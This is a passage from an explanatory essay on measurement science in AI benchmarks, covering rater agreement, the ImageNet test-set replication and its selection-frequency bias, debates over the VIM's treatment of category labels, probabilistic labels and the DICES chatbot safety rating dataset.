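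For sadness, raters in different cities agree almost as well as raters in the same city. For contentment, raters in Kuala Lumpur agree with one another better than raters in either of the other cities do, but they don't agree at all with raters in Mexico City. A team that hired only in Kuala Lumpur would have seen a reliability of 0.64, above the customary threshold of 0.6, and no sign of this disagreement. Bootstrapping would not have revealed it either, because it resamples the same group of raters. We can't tell from the labels whether raters saw the faces differently or understood the word "contentment" differently, in which case the labels from the two cities measure different things.

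Low reliability can mislead in the opposite direction. The reliability of the awe labels is only 0.12 in both Mexico City and Budapest, which would usually disqualify the data. The normalised value of 0.69 suggests that the two cities still share a faint signal, which more raters per video would make clearer. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend judging reliability against a repeat of the same task rather than a fixed threshold. For a dataset with no repeat, they suggest having trusted raters, such as doctors or linguists, relabel a random sample. If the crowd raters agreed with each other much more than the trusted raters did, that could point to collusion or to guidelines that oversimplify the task.

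The normalised figure is unstable when the reliabilities are very small. For contemplation in Mexico City and Budapest, it is 0.07 divided by 0.08, so a small error in either number changes it a lot. Wong and colleagues provide no formula for confidence intervals and leave the behaviour of κₓ for very rare labels to later work. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) adds a fourth, international group of raters for the same task. By a somewhat different statistic, these raters agreed with one another less than those in any single city did, for every emotion. Even the good agreement on love and sadness did not clearly extend to them.

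## Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In the repeats described so far, researchers kept the test items and changed the people or the software. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, changed the items as well. They built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by following its published procedure with new photographs and new crowd workers, then scored 67 existing classifiers on it. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order. The classifiers are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because a second team traced most of the lost accuracy to noise in the workers' votes.

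### The original procedure and the rebuilt one

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million photographs filed under nouns from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Most papers use the version from a 2012 competition, which has 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and throne, and 50,000 labelled test images. A classifier's top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which its first choice of class matches the label.

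The ImageNet team searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for the name of a class and showed the results to workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers ticked the images that contained the object, rather than naming what they saw. An image entered the dataset if enough workers ticked it. Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who accept an image for a class its *selection frequency*. The class of an image is a nominal property, but selection frequency and accuracy are proportions, so the usual arithmetic of measurement applies to them.

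| | Original test set | Rebuilt test set |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Flickr | Flickr, photographs from the one or two years after July 2012 |
| Search terms | WordNet synonyms, some extended or translated | The same |
| Task | Tick the images in a grid that show the class | Nearly the same wording and layout, 48 images per grid |
| Workers | Mechanical Turk, around 2010–2012 | Mechanical Turk, 2018, at least ten per image |
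| Rule for accepting images | An agreement threshold for each class | Match the selection frequencies of the original images |
| Size | 50,000 images | 10,000 images |

Recht and colleagues could not use the same workers as in 2010 or the original thresholds, which the ImageNet team had not published. They therefore put some of the original test images into every grid and recorded how often the new workers accepted them. For each class, they sorted these images into five bands by selection frequency, then drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish images had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that band. They matched each class separately because acceptance rates varied widely between classes. Workers accepted nearly every image of an African elephant, but many took "nail" to mean a fingernail and rejected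 pictures of metal nails.

This comes closer to calibration than the control items in WordSim-353 did, since it uses shared objects to relate one panel's readings to another's. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the originals, so on these figures the two sets matched closely. The team then inspected every image by hand and replaced the wrong ones, which took 33 rounds. The replacements raised the accuracy of the classifier they tracked by about four points, so this step can't have caused the drop.

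### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues list eight classifiers from across the range of scores:

| Classifier | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
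| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

Only one of the 28 pairs of models changes order, and the two models in that pair are nearly tied on the new images. Belz's measure P is therefore 27/28, or 0.96. Her CV* is about 14 for PNASNet and 25 for AlexNet. The findings reproduced very well but the values reproduced poorly, much as they did when the four word-similarity systems kept their order on three sets of ratings.

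There are three possible reasons for a drop like this, and Recht and colleagues write the total as their sum:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

Sampling error comes from having a finite number of images. With 10,000 of them, it is at most about one point either way at 95% confidence, which is far too small. The adaptivity gap arises when developers spend years adjusting their classifiers to the same test images and so fit accidents of those images. Later classifiers, which had more opportunity for this, should then have lost more on new images. In fact they lost slightly less. Across the classifiers,

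new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that an equal amount of overfitting in every classifier would escape this check. They attribute most of the drop to the distribution gap, meaning that the new images were harder.

They also offer a simple model of how a harder test can lower every score and leave the order alone. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

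accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Raising μ lowers every accuracy, but the classifier with more skill still scores higher. Suppose the new images reduce the quantity in brackets by 0.3 for every classifier. A classifier at 80% falls to 71% and one at 60% falls to 48%. The weaker classifier loses more points even though neither has overfitted. The model relies on skill being a single number. If one classifier is better at dogs and another at furniture, a different mix of images could reverse their ranking.

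To find out how much the choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same candidates. For one, they sampled images that at least 70% of workers had accepted. For the other, they took the ten images in each class that workers had accepted most often.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
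| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same site, but the average score varies by 14 points depending on the rule for accepting images. This is about the same as the gap between the best and worst neural networks developed after AlexNet. A measurement procedure for such a benchmark therefore has to state this rule as well as the labelling task.

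The first row of the table is puzzling. Images that workers select more often are easier for classifiers, and the matched images had a slightly higher selection frequency than the originals. They should therefore have been slightly easier, but they were much harder.

### How noisy votes made the new images harder

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found an explanation in the matching process. Each image has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would accept it, and ten votes give only an estimate of it. The estimate is right on average for any given image, but matching starts from an estimate and looks for images that share it. Images with the same estimate can have different true frequencies on average, depending on where they came from.

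For a small example, suppose there are only two kinds of image. Nine in ten workers would accept a clear image, and six in ten would accept a doubtful one. Clear images make up 80% of the original test set, which earlier workers have already filtered, but only 20% of the raw Flickr pool. With ten voters, the chance of exactly eight acceptances is 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.19 for a clear image and 45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 0.12 for a doubtful one. Out of 1,000 images from each source, this gives:

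| | Original test set | Flickr pool |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images with eight votes | 155 | 39 |
| Doubtful images with eight votes | 24 | 97 |
| Share that are clear | 87% | 29% |

Every image in the table has an observed selection frequency of 0.8, so the matching procedure treats them as equivalent. But it would often replace a clear original image with a doubtful new one that got a couple of extra votes by chance. If a team matches this way at every number of votes, 54% of its new images will be clear instead of 80%. A classifier that is right on 85% of clear images and 55% of doubtful ones would drop from 79% accuracy to 71%.

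The recorded votes would not reveal the problem, because the average observed frequency is 0.84 in both sets by construction. It would show up only when a fresh group of workers judged the images and accepted 84% of the originals but 76% of the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping the ones that land heads every time, which would look rigged if judged by those flips alone.

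More voters reduce the bias but never quite remove it. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues describe the true frequencies in the Flickr pool by a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and those in ImageNet by a similar distribution shifted upwards. With n voters per image, the matched set is then a mixture:

matched set = [n / (n + α + β)] × ImageNet + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] × Flickr pool.

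If α and β are both 2, 10 voters produce a set in which 29% of the images are distributed like the unfiltered pool. With 40 voters, the share falls to 9%.

To test the explanation on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers vote on each image, with old and new images mixed in the same grids. The workers accepted the originals 85.2% of the time and the new images 80.7% of the time. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the originals and 73% for the new images, so the new images' apparent lead of two points became a deficit of about 4.5 points.

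The new workers also accepted the original photographs 14 percentage points more often than the earlier workers had. The page they worked on was almost unchanged, but Engstrom and colleagues paid about twice as much, admitted only workers with a good record and changed the mix of images in each grid. They argue that these changes affected old and new images alike, because workers couldn't tell which were which. Selection frequency is evidently not very reproducible, and a figure such as 0.7 means little without a description of the workers.

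They also found the bias in the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected, so a change of workers can't explain it. When they matched images using five of the votes and checked against the rest, the selection frequency from the first five was two or three points too high. Using fewer votes also made the replica harder, as the theory predicts. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 points with ten voters to 14 with five.

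Engstrom and colleagues used three steps to estimate how much of the drop this accounts for, each of which removes more of the noise. They first grouped the new images by their number of votes out of 40, calculated the accuracy in each group, and averaged these accuracies, weighting each by the share of original images with that number of votes. This is the same matching as before with less noise, so some of the bias remains. Next they applied the jackknife, a standard method that repeats a calculation with one observation left out each time and uses the change to estimate the bias from having so few observations. Finally, they fitted a statistical model in which every image has an unknown true frequency and each vote is a coin flip weighted by that frequency, and calculated the accuracy from the fitted frequencies.

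| Estimate | Average drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Before correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Matched again with 40 votes per image | 5.7 |
| Jackknife | 4.6 |
| Statistical model | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, the difference in selection frequency explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, including that workers differ only by chance. Some workers tick more boxes than others regardless of the picture, and Engstrom and colleagues suspect that allowing for this would explain more of the gap. Part of the remainder may come from the original images having passed inspection by workers in both 2010 and 2018, whose standards probably differed, while the new images passed only the 2018 inspection. Overfitting could also contribute. After the correction, each point gained on the old test corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one,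 so there is still no sign of diminishing returns, but there is no longer a sign of increasing returns either.

Recht and colleagues were therefore right that the new images were harder and that classifiers struggle with harder images, but they missed that their own matching had made the images harder. In the terms used for the oil baths in the first section, an error in the first measurement, in which people judged the images, passed into the second, in which the images were used to test the classifiers. The errors in individual votes were random, and averaging over 10,000 images would normally cancel them. But the team selected images by those votes, so it tended to keep images whose votes erred upwards. This turned random noise in the votes into a systematic error in the scores, which the one-point confidence interval, a Type A estimate, did not cover. Choosing images with one group of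 workers and checking the match with another would have exposed the error.

### Whether a stable order is enough

One response is that the lost points never mattered. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, that rankings are their "primary scientific export". Accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but the order of the models does. If a benchmark is meant to help researchers choose which of two methods to build on, its scores don't need to meet a metrologist's standards. The field has mostly used benchmarks this way. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing one.

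Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it while keeping its size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each. They excluded every ImageNet class and used no human labellers. Software picked images from a huge web collection by how well their captions matched a dictionary definition, which left many wrong labels. They trained nine well-known designs from scratch, from AlexNet to recent networks, with the same tuning budget for each. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies ran from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

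Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that ranking models may not even require clean labels. If a fraction e of the test labels is wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy a will score about (1 − e) × a, because its predictions will rarely match a wrong label by chance. With 10% of labels wrong, classifiers with true accuracies of 80% and 70% will score about 72% and 63%, so the gap shrinks slightly but the order stays the same.

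However, the nine designs were milestones, each notably different from the last, and large gaps in accuracy are easy to reproduce. The top four classifiers in the 2019 experiment were within half a point of one another, and their order changed on the new images. Judging whether two neighbouring classifiers are ranked correctly therefore requires knowing the uncertainty of their scores. Wrong labels are also not always random. Classifiers learn from training images that people labelled in a similar way, so a classifier may score higher by reproducing the labellers' habits. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored many classifiers against new human labels. Accuracy on the old labels predicted accuracy on the new ones well among the weaker half of the classifiers, but less well among the stronger half.

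Hardt himself does not extend the argument to language models. Their developers train them on differing and often undisclosed parts of the internet, so one model may have practised a task far more than another. Many language benchmarks also combine scores from numerous tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can then reorder the leaders. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the problem with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is

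τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Between two benchmarks, τ averaged only 0.52, so about a quarter of model pairs switched order. In a post about the work, Zhang (2026) warns that someone who chooses a model using one popular benchmark might have chosen a different model using another.

Their remedy is to give every model the same training on a benchmark's own practice material before testing it. This raised the average τ to 0.76, so only about one pair of models in eight changed places. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on related tasks without any practice material. These results support Hardt's view that there is a stable order of models. But this order ranks models after extra training, whereas a company that buys a model usually wants to know how it performs as delivered.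 In the VIM's terms, the measurand has changed. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models directly is still useful for judging whether they are ready to deploy.

Other uses of a benchmark depend on the scores themselves as well as the ranking. Suppose a regulator in 2019 had required 75% accuracy on ImageNet. Of the 67 classifiers, 41 would have passed on the original test images and none on the rebuilt ones, although the two rankings were nearly identical. Scores for current systems can also differ when the rankings agree. *K-Bench* (2026) tests nine models on requests from working scientists, with three AI judges marking all 1,602 runs. The judges ranked the runs in nearly the same order (Kendall's W was 0.955, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their average marks differed by as much as a full point. Two judges' marks put two models at the level that the marking scheme describes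 for a score of 8, while the third judge's marks put no model at that level.

Safety claims usually concern how often a system fails. A developer may say that a system rarely helps with dangerous requests, but ranking first would not support that claim if every system in the ranking failed often.

Comparisons across test sets also need accuracy values, or at least a way to convert them, such as the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted. ResNet-152 scored 67.0% on the rebuilt set, which converts to (67.0 + 20.2)/1.11 ≈ 78.6% on the original, close to its actual 78.3%. The line holds for classifiers like the ones used to fit it, but there is no reason to expect the same for people. In a smaller experiment with CIFAR-10, another set of labelled pictures, Recht and colleagues found that the shift to new images hardly affected human accuracy. So a classifier that outscores people on one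 test set may fall behind them on the next. A claim of "human-level" performance therefore depends on the accuracy values, which failed to reproduce, even though it sounds like a simple ranking.

Hardt's argument is therefore convincing for its original purpose of choosing between methods of the same kind that differ by more than the noise. Deciding whether a system is good enough still requires measured values.

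### ImageNet in 2026

Accuracy on the 50,000 test images is still the most widely reported figure in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), even though the field has moved on to far larger models. By 2020 the labels had become a limiting factor. *Are we done with ImageNet?* marked both ImageNet's own labels and classifiers' answers against new human judgements, and several classifiers scored higher than the labels.

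Later checks suggest why. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes the relabelling of images from 625 of the 1,000 classes, in which trained annotators marked every ImageNet class they could see in each image. About 40% of the images showed more than one class, so a classifier could correctly name an object in the image and still be marked wrong. About 5% showed none of the classes, so a classifier could score above roughly 95% on the original labels for those 625 classes only by repeating some of the errors in those labels.

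Correcting the labels has not produced an agreed standard. Earlier teams kept the original list of classes, some of which overlap, and their corrections contradict one another. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* relabels the test images again, aiming for complete labels that stay as compatible as possible with the old ones. It also finds that mistakes in ImageNet's labels carry over into test sets derived from it, so two such sets can agree while sharing the same errors.

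Both 2026 projects showed their annotators the predictions of AI models. The predictions make it practical to look for all 1,000 classes, which are too many for anyone to keep in mind. They may also draw annotators towards the answers that models tend to give, which would make the new labels less independent of the systems they are meant to test.

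## Whether category labels can be measured at all

The labels in ImageNet are names of things, such as goldfish and throne, and most benchmarks built from human labels also use categories. Metrologists call such a label the value of a nominal property. The third edition of the VIM (2008) excludes nominal properties from measurement.

In VIM entry 1.30, the JCGM defines a nominal property as one that "has no magnitude". Its examples include the colour of a paint sample and a two-letter country code. In a note about reference materials, the JCGM uses "examination" rather than "measurement" for finding the value of such a property, and adds that the uncertainty of an examination is not a measurement uncertainty. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the VIM's third edition has no entry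 defining examination. The GUM's methods apply only to quantities, except in one part on deciding whether a measured value falls within permitted limits.

Bilson and colleagues explain the distinction using psychologist Stevens's four scales of measurement. Each scale also allows the statistics of the scales above it in the table.

| Scale | Example | What people can compare | Typical value | Spread |
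|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Blood group | Same or different | Mode (most common value) | No agreed statistic |
| Ordinal | Stage of cancer | Order | Median | Interquartile range |
| Interval | Calendar year | Differences | Mean | Standard deviation |
| Ratio | Length | Ratios | Mean | Standard deviation |

Stevens regarded sorting things into categories as the lowest form of measurement, so other fields have not always used the word as narrowly as the VIM does.

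### The draft fourth edition

The VIM's working group began looking for the best way to integrate nominal and ordinal properties after a JCGM decision in May 2017, according to a poster, JCGM's *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology* (2018). The draft that ISO/IEC put to a vote from April to July 2026 has a new chapter on nominal properties with 20 entries. The drafters took most of them from a vocabulary for clinical laboratories. Many are twins of existing terms, shown here for a benchmark in which raters sort forum comments into insults, threats and jokes:

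| Term for quantities | Term for nominal properties | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Examinand | The kind of comment |
| Measurement principle | Examination principle | Perhaps a shared sense of what an insult is |
| Measurement procedure | Examination procedure | Guidelines, choice of raters, voting rule |
| Measured value | Examined value | "Insult" |
| Measurement uncertainty | Examination uncertainty | Doubt about the category |
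| Measurement standard | Examination standard | Comments with an agreed category, for checking raters |
| Precision, repeatability, reproducibility | No entry | How often repeated votes give the same category |
| Resolution | No entry | Categories have no smallest step |

The absence of the terms "precision", "repeatability" and "reproducibility" is awkward for benchmarks, because Welty and colleagues wanted researchers to adopt these terms above all. Researchers who want to describe how well two panels' categories agree will still have to borrow them from the chapters on quantities.

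The draft keeps the existing definition of measurement, which the JCGM reviewed after consulting its member organisations. It also still counts ordinal properties as quantities, although their differences and ratios are undefined. The drafters say they wanted to minimise changes on that point.

A dispute over the definition of uncertainty held up the new chapter. According to the minutes of a January meeting, JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the GUM's working group wanted to define measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains after measuring. Mari and colleagues object to this kind of wording. In a poll of about 450 people at a July 2025 webinar, two-thirds favoured the new definition, but half also said they needed more justification for it. The VIM's working group therefore kept the older, mathematical definition and took its definition of examination uncertainty from the clinical vocabulary.

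At the same meeting, the JCGM decided to give its members six months to vote on publication. It would consider only editorial comments and save technical ones for a later edition. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the fourth edition had been adopted, so the third appears to remain in force. The draft's foreword already describes the text as adopted by national bodies, but this wording seems to be meant for the final version, since the list of main changes below it is still a row of x's. The JCGM next meets on 22 January 2027.

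### The dispute over the word

Comments on an earlier draft, which the JCGM (2023) published with its working group's replies, show how far metrologists disagree. One commenter proposed defining a quantity as any property that people can compare by ratio, order or equivalence, which would make blood groups quantities and the new chapter unnecessary. The working group replied that this contradicts "a century-long tradition" and treats "quantity" as a synonym of "property". Another commenter wrote that chemists and biologists already talk about qualitative measurement and identify a substance by measuring quantities and interpreting the results. The working group replied that the scope of measurement was a strategic question, which it had settled with the JCGM.

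PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, took the opposite view and suggested deleting the chapter. It argued that metrology is the science of measurement and measurement concerns only quantities, so examination does not directly belong to metrology. IUPAC, which had helped to issue the clinical vocabulary, complained that the draft invented terms with no current use. It wanted to keep only four terms and possibly add "attribute agreement analysis", a statistical check on how consistently people classify things. Adding that term would have brought the VIM closer to inter-rater reliability, but the working group considered specific statistical procedures outside its scope.

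Some commenters also had reservations about the word "examination". The body representing laboratory accreditation warned that medical laboratories already use it for work that can include measurement, but had no convincing alternative. Another commenter preferred "classification", because people often classify things without a detailed inspection or formal test. The working group kept "examination" as the preferred term and accepted "classification" as an alternative. In a separate file of comments on the definition of measurement, also from the JCGM (2023), a commenter objected that a note mentioning examination blurred the VIM's central notion. The working group kept the note because people use "measurement" in different ways.

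National institutes are divided too. Bilson and colleagues cite publications from the US institute, NIST, that use "measurement" for both quantities and categories, and one from New Zealand's institute that argues for a similarly broad definition.

Identifying bacteria requires a written procedure, reference samples and a statement of uncertainty as much as weighing them does, and the draft's duplication of so many terms reflects this. A separate word for assigning categories would avoid the suggestion of arithmetic that categories don't support, but a benchmark's makers need the same three things whichever word they use.

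IUPAC raised a more practical problem with a proposed measure of how often an examination gives the right category. IUPAC noted that the measure required a reference value for the item, and most test items have none. The working group answered that nobody can determine accuracy without one. Both points are correct, and together they support Welty and colleagues' objection to calling agreement with a majority vote "accuracy". The 2026 draft no longer lists the measure among its entries.

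### A probability for each category

Bilson and colleagues, who work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), propose a way to state the uncertainty of a category. Instead of a single class, the result is a probability for each of the K possible classes:

p = (p₁, p₂, …, p_K), with p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = 1.

This was designed for AI classifiers, which often output a set of probabilities. It can also describe a panel of raters, since the probabilities may come from observed frequencies.

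Suppose ten raters classify a comment, and seven choose insult, two choose threat and one chooses joke. The mode is insult and the distribution is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An average would be meaningless. If the team codes the three categories as 1, 2 and 3, the average is 1.4, but if it codes them in the reverse order, the average is 2.6. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the votes are, does not depend on the codes:

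H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten votes agreed and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if they were split evenly among the three categories. Bilson and colleagues divide by this maximum so that every result lies between 0 and 1. Here that gives 1.16/1.58 ≈ 0.73.

They compare seven statistics of this kind, all equal to 0 for certainty and 1 for an even split. Four of them are worked out here for the same comment and for another on which the raters split 7, 3 and 0:

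| Statistic | Based on | 7–2–1 | 7–3–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | All the shares | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Index of qualitative variation | Sum of the squared shares | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Wilcox's variation ratio | Only the largest share | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coefficient of nominal variation | Distance from an even split | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Wilcox's ratio can't distinguish the two comments because insult has 70% of the votes in both. The other three statistics are lower for the second comment, where the raters ruled out one category. No statistic is correct for every purpose, so a figure such as 0.45 means little unless the researcher names the formula. For further calculations, Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on the whole distribution, which researchers normally can't recover from a summary.

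A classifier's score of 0.7 is supposed to be the probability that the item belongs to the class, but seven votes out of ten may mean something else. Suppose seven raters call a comment an insult, two call it a threat, and one chooses the third category. Suppose also that the comment really belongs to one of the three categories, all equally likely beforehand, and that each rater independently has a 70% chance of naming the right one and a 15% chance of naming each of the others. The votes then favour insult over threat by (0.7/0.15)⁵, or about 2,200 to 1. The probability of insult is above 99.9%, and the entropy of the distribution over the three categories is below 0.01 bits.

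The 1.16 bits therefore describe the spread of opinion among the raters. They also describe the uncertainty of the category only if there is no further fact for the raters to discover. That may be true of an insult, which depends partly on how people take it, but not of a bird's species. Bilson and colleagues note that uncertainty can also arise when the available information fits more than one class. A comment shown without the rest of its thread could be an insult or a joke between friends, and adding raters would not supply the missing context.

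The distribution also shows how reproducible the winning category is, which Wong and Paritosh had no formula for. If 70% of all potential raters would choose insult, and 20% and 10% would choose the other two categories, insult would win outright in about 95% of new panels of ten but only 78% of panels of three.

One of the NPL team's examples shows how much still depends on the labels. They trained a classifier to recognise four types of land cover, such as forest and cropland, in satellite images of a part of Scotland. Their labels came from existing maps, which another classifier had produced. They kept only the 4.7% of the area where the class had been stable for three years and the earlier classifier had given it a probability above 95%. The new classifier mislabelled 1.2% of the test pixels from the year it was trained on and 5.7% of those from the next year. Its error rate could be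 much higher on the rest of the area, which presumably includes most of the ambiguous places.

### Scores as quantities

The restriction on the word "measurement" affects the labelling of items far more than the scoring of systems. "Insult" is the result of an examination, but a system's accuracy over 1,000 comments is a count divided by a count. The 2026 draft treats counts and ratios as "quantities with the unit one". A score of 840 out of 1,000 is therefore a quantity, and its standard uncertainty from the choice of comments is

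√(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012,

if the comments are a random sample.

Uncertainty about the categories carries over into the score. Bilson and colleagues give a rule for a calculation that depends on an uncertain class. One works out the expected result μ_k for each possible class, then weights it by the probability of that class:

E[z] = Σ p_k μ_k.

The score z is 1 if the system's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. If the system answers "insult" for the comment above, its expected score against a rater picked at random is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.7. Against the majority label it would score 1. On a benchmark made up only of such comments, a system that always gave the most common answer would score 100% against the majority and 70% against a random rater. Both are legitimate measurements of different quantities, so anyone who publishes an accuracy should state which one it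 is.

Some categories are really quantities with a cut-off. The GUM's part on permitted limits covers these, for example when a laboratory measures the mercury in a water sample and reports only whether it passes. The offensive comment from the first section had an average rating of 5.0 with a standard uncertainty of 1.1. If a benchmark labels everything above 4 as offensive, and the errors are roughly normal, the cumulative normal distribution Φ gives the probability that this comment belongs in the offensive category:

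Φ((5.0 − 4) / 1.1) ≈ 0.82.

The cut-off of 4 is somebody's judgement, unlike a legal limit for mercury, which is fixed. Bilson and colleagues note that a cut-off chosen from experience adds uncertainty that the standard method leaves out. The method would not work at all for choosing between insult, threat and joke, because these do not lie along a single scale.

### Whether ratings can be averaged

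The last calculation assumed that a team can average ratings from 0 to 10. By the JCGM's definitions, such ratings are ordinal quantities, like its example of pain on a scale from zero to five, so collecting them counts as measurement. But the JCGM says that differences between ordinal quantities have no physical meaning, and Stevens's scheme allows means and standard deviations only for interval and ratio scales. Applied strictly, these restrictions would rule out the averages in WordSim-353 and the standard uncertainties calculated from them.

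The objection matters because the spacing between ratings can change results. Suppose five raters all give one comment a 5, and give another 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. The first has the higher mean, 5.0 against 4.8. Now suppose offensiveness grows with the square of the rating, so that a step near the top of the scale is a bigger increase than a step near the bottom. The means become 25 and 30.8, and the second comment ranks as more offensive. We can't tell from the ratings alone which spacing is right. The median avoids the problem, since the second comment has the higher median in both cases.

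Spearman's correlation solves only part of this problem. It uses only the order of the averages, but the averages themselves depend on the spacing of the scale.

But the benchmark would lose much of its ability to rank the 353 word pairs if it used medians. When an odd number of raters give whole numbers from 0 to 10, the median can take only 11 values, so the pairs would fall into at most 11 groups of ties. An average over 13 people makes finer distinctions, though some of those distinctions may come from the spacing of the scale.

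A team can check whether the spacing matters for a particular comparison by counting, for each possible cut-off, the share of raters at or above it. If one item's share is never lower than the other's, changing the spacing while keeping the ratings in order cannot reverse which item has the higher mean. The two comments fail this test. All five raters gave the first exactly 5, while only three gave the second at least 5, but at least one of those three gave it 6 or more. Items with very different ratings, such as king–queen and king–cabbage, will usually pass. It seems reasonable to keep using means for such comparisons, and to be wary of small differences between items that raters disagree about. An ordinal scale cannot support claims that one comment is twice as offensive as another.

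Psychologists have other ways of dealing with ordered answers. One commenter reminded the JCGM that researchers in education and health have studied them since the 1960s, with people rather than devices as the instruments. The commenter cited works including one on Rasch models, which estimate an underlying quantity from the pattern of people's answers. The working group called the topic too advanced for a basic vocabulary and left it to a fifth edition.

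### Measurement institutes on AI evaluation

The JCGM has started to consider AI but has not yet issued guidance on evaluating it. In November 2025, the GUM's working group held a workshop with four talks by experts from national institutes. According to the JCGM, the main conclusions were that metrologists and AI researchers need shared terms, that metrological principles can help assure the quality of AI data and results, and that uncertainty matters in "AI classification and examination tasks". The last phrase suggests that the new vocabulary for nominal properties may be used in AI.

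NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published a list of open questions by Keller, Steed and Bergman in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They write that many evaluations lack a precise account of what was measured, let alone of whether the measurements are valid. For instance, a benchmark may record accuracy on mathematics problems while its users draw conclusions about mathematical reasoning. They ask how evaluators should identify and report sources of uncertainty, how to compare models when benchmarks conflict, what benchmark developers should publish, and when an AI system can reliably judge another. They don't discuss whether assigning a category counts as measurement, and none of their questions is specifically about the reproducibility of human labels.

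In practice, NIST uses "measurement" broadly. Its online catalogue, *AI Metrics and Measurement Methods*, lists whole benchmarks as measurement methods, a term that the VIM reserves for general types of operation. The catalogue includes CrowS-Pairs, the stereotype test that Wallach and colleagues criticised for leaving crowd workers to interpret its central concept. NIST states that listing a method does not mean endorsing it, and anyone can submit an entry for public review.

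The catalogue also includes Cohen's kappa, which, like accuracy, turns category labels into a quantity. Kappa corrects agreement for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, but for exactly two raters, so a benchmark with ten votes per comment would need alpha or a similar statistic.

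## How many raters and items a chatbot safety benchmark needs

Benchmark teams usually collect three to five labels for each item, too few to show how opinion on that item divides. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected between 60 and 123 labels per item for a set of chatbot conversations to study how judgements of safety differ between groups of people. That is enough for other researchers to draw smaller panels from the data and see what results a cheaper benchmark would have produced.

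### Conversations with over a hundred ratings each

The conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each has at most five turns, and raters judge only the chatbot's last reply. For one part of the dataset, DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of the 990 conversations. For the other, DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories.

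The DICES-350 raters answered 16 safety questions about each reply, on harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. They could answer "yes" (unsafe), "no" or "unsure". The team counted a rater's overall verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was an "unsure" but no "yes", and safe if every answer was "no". Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

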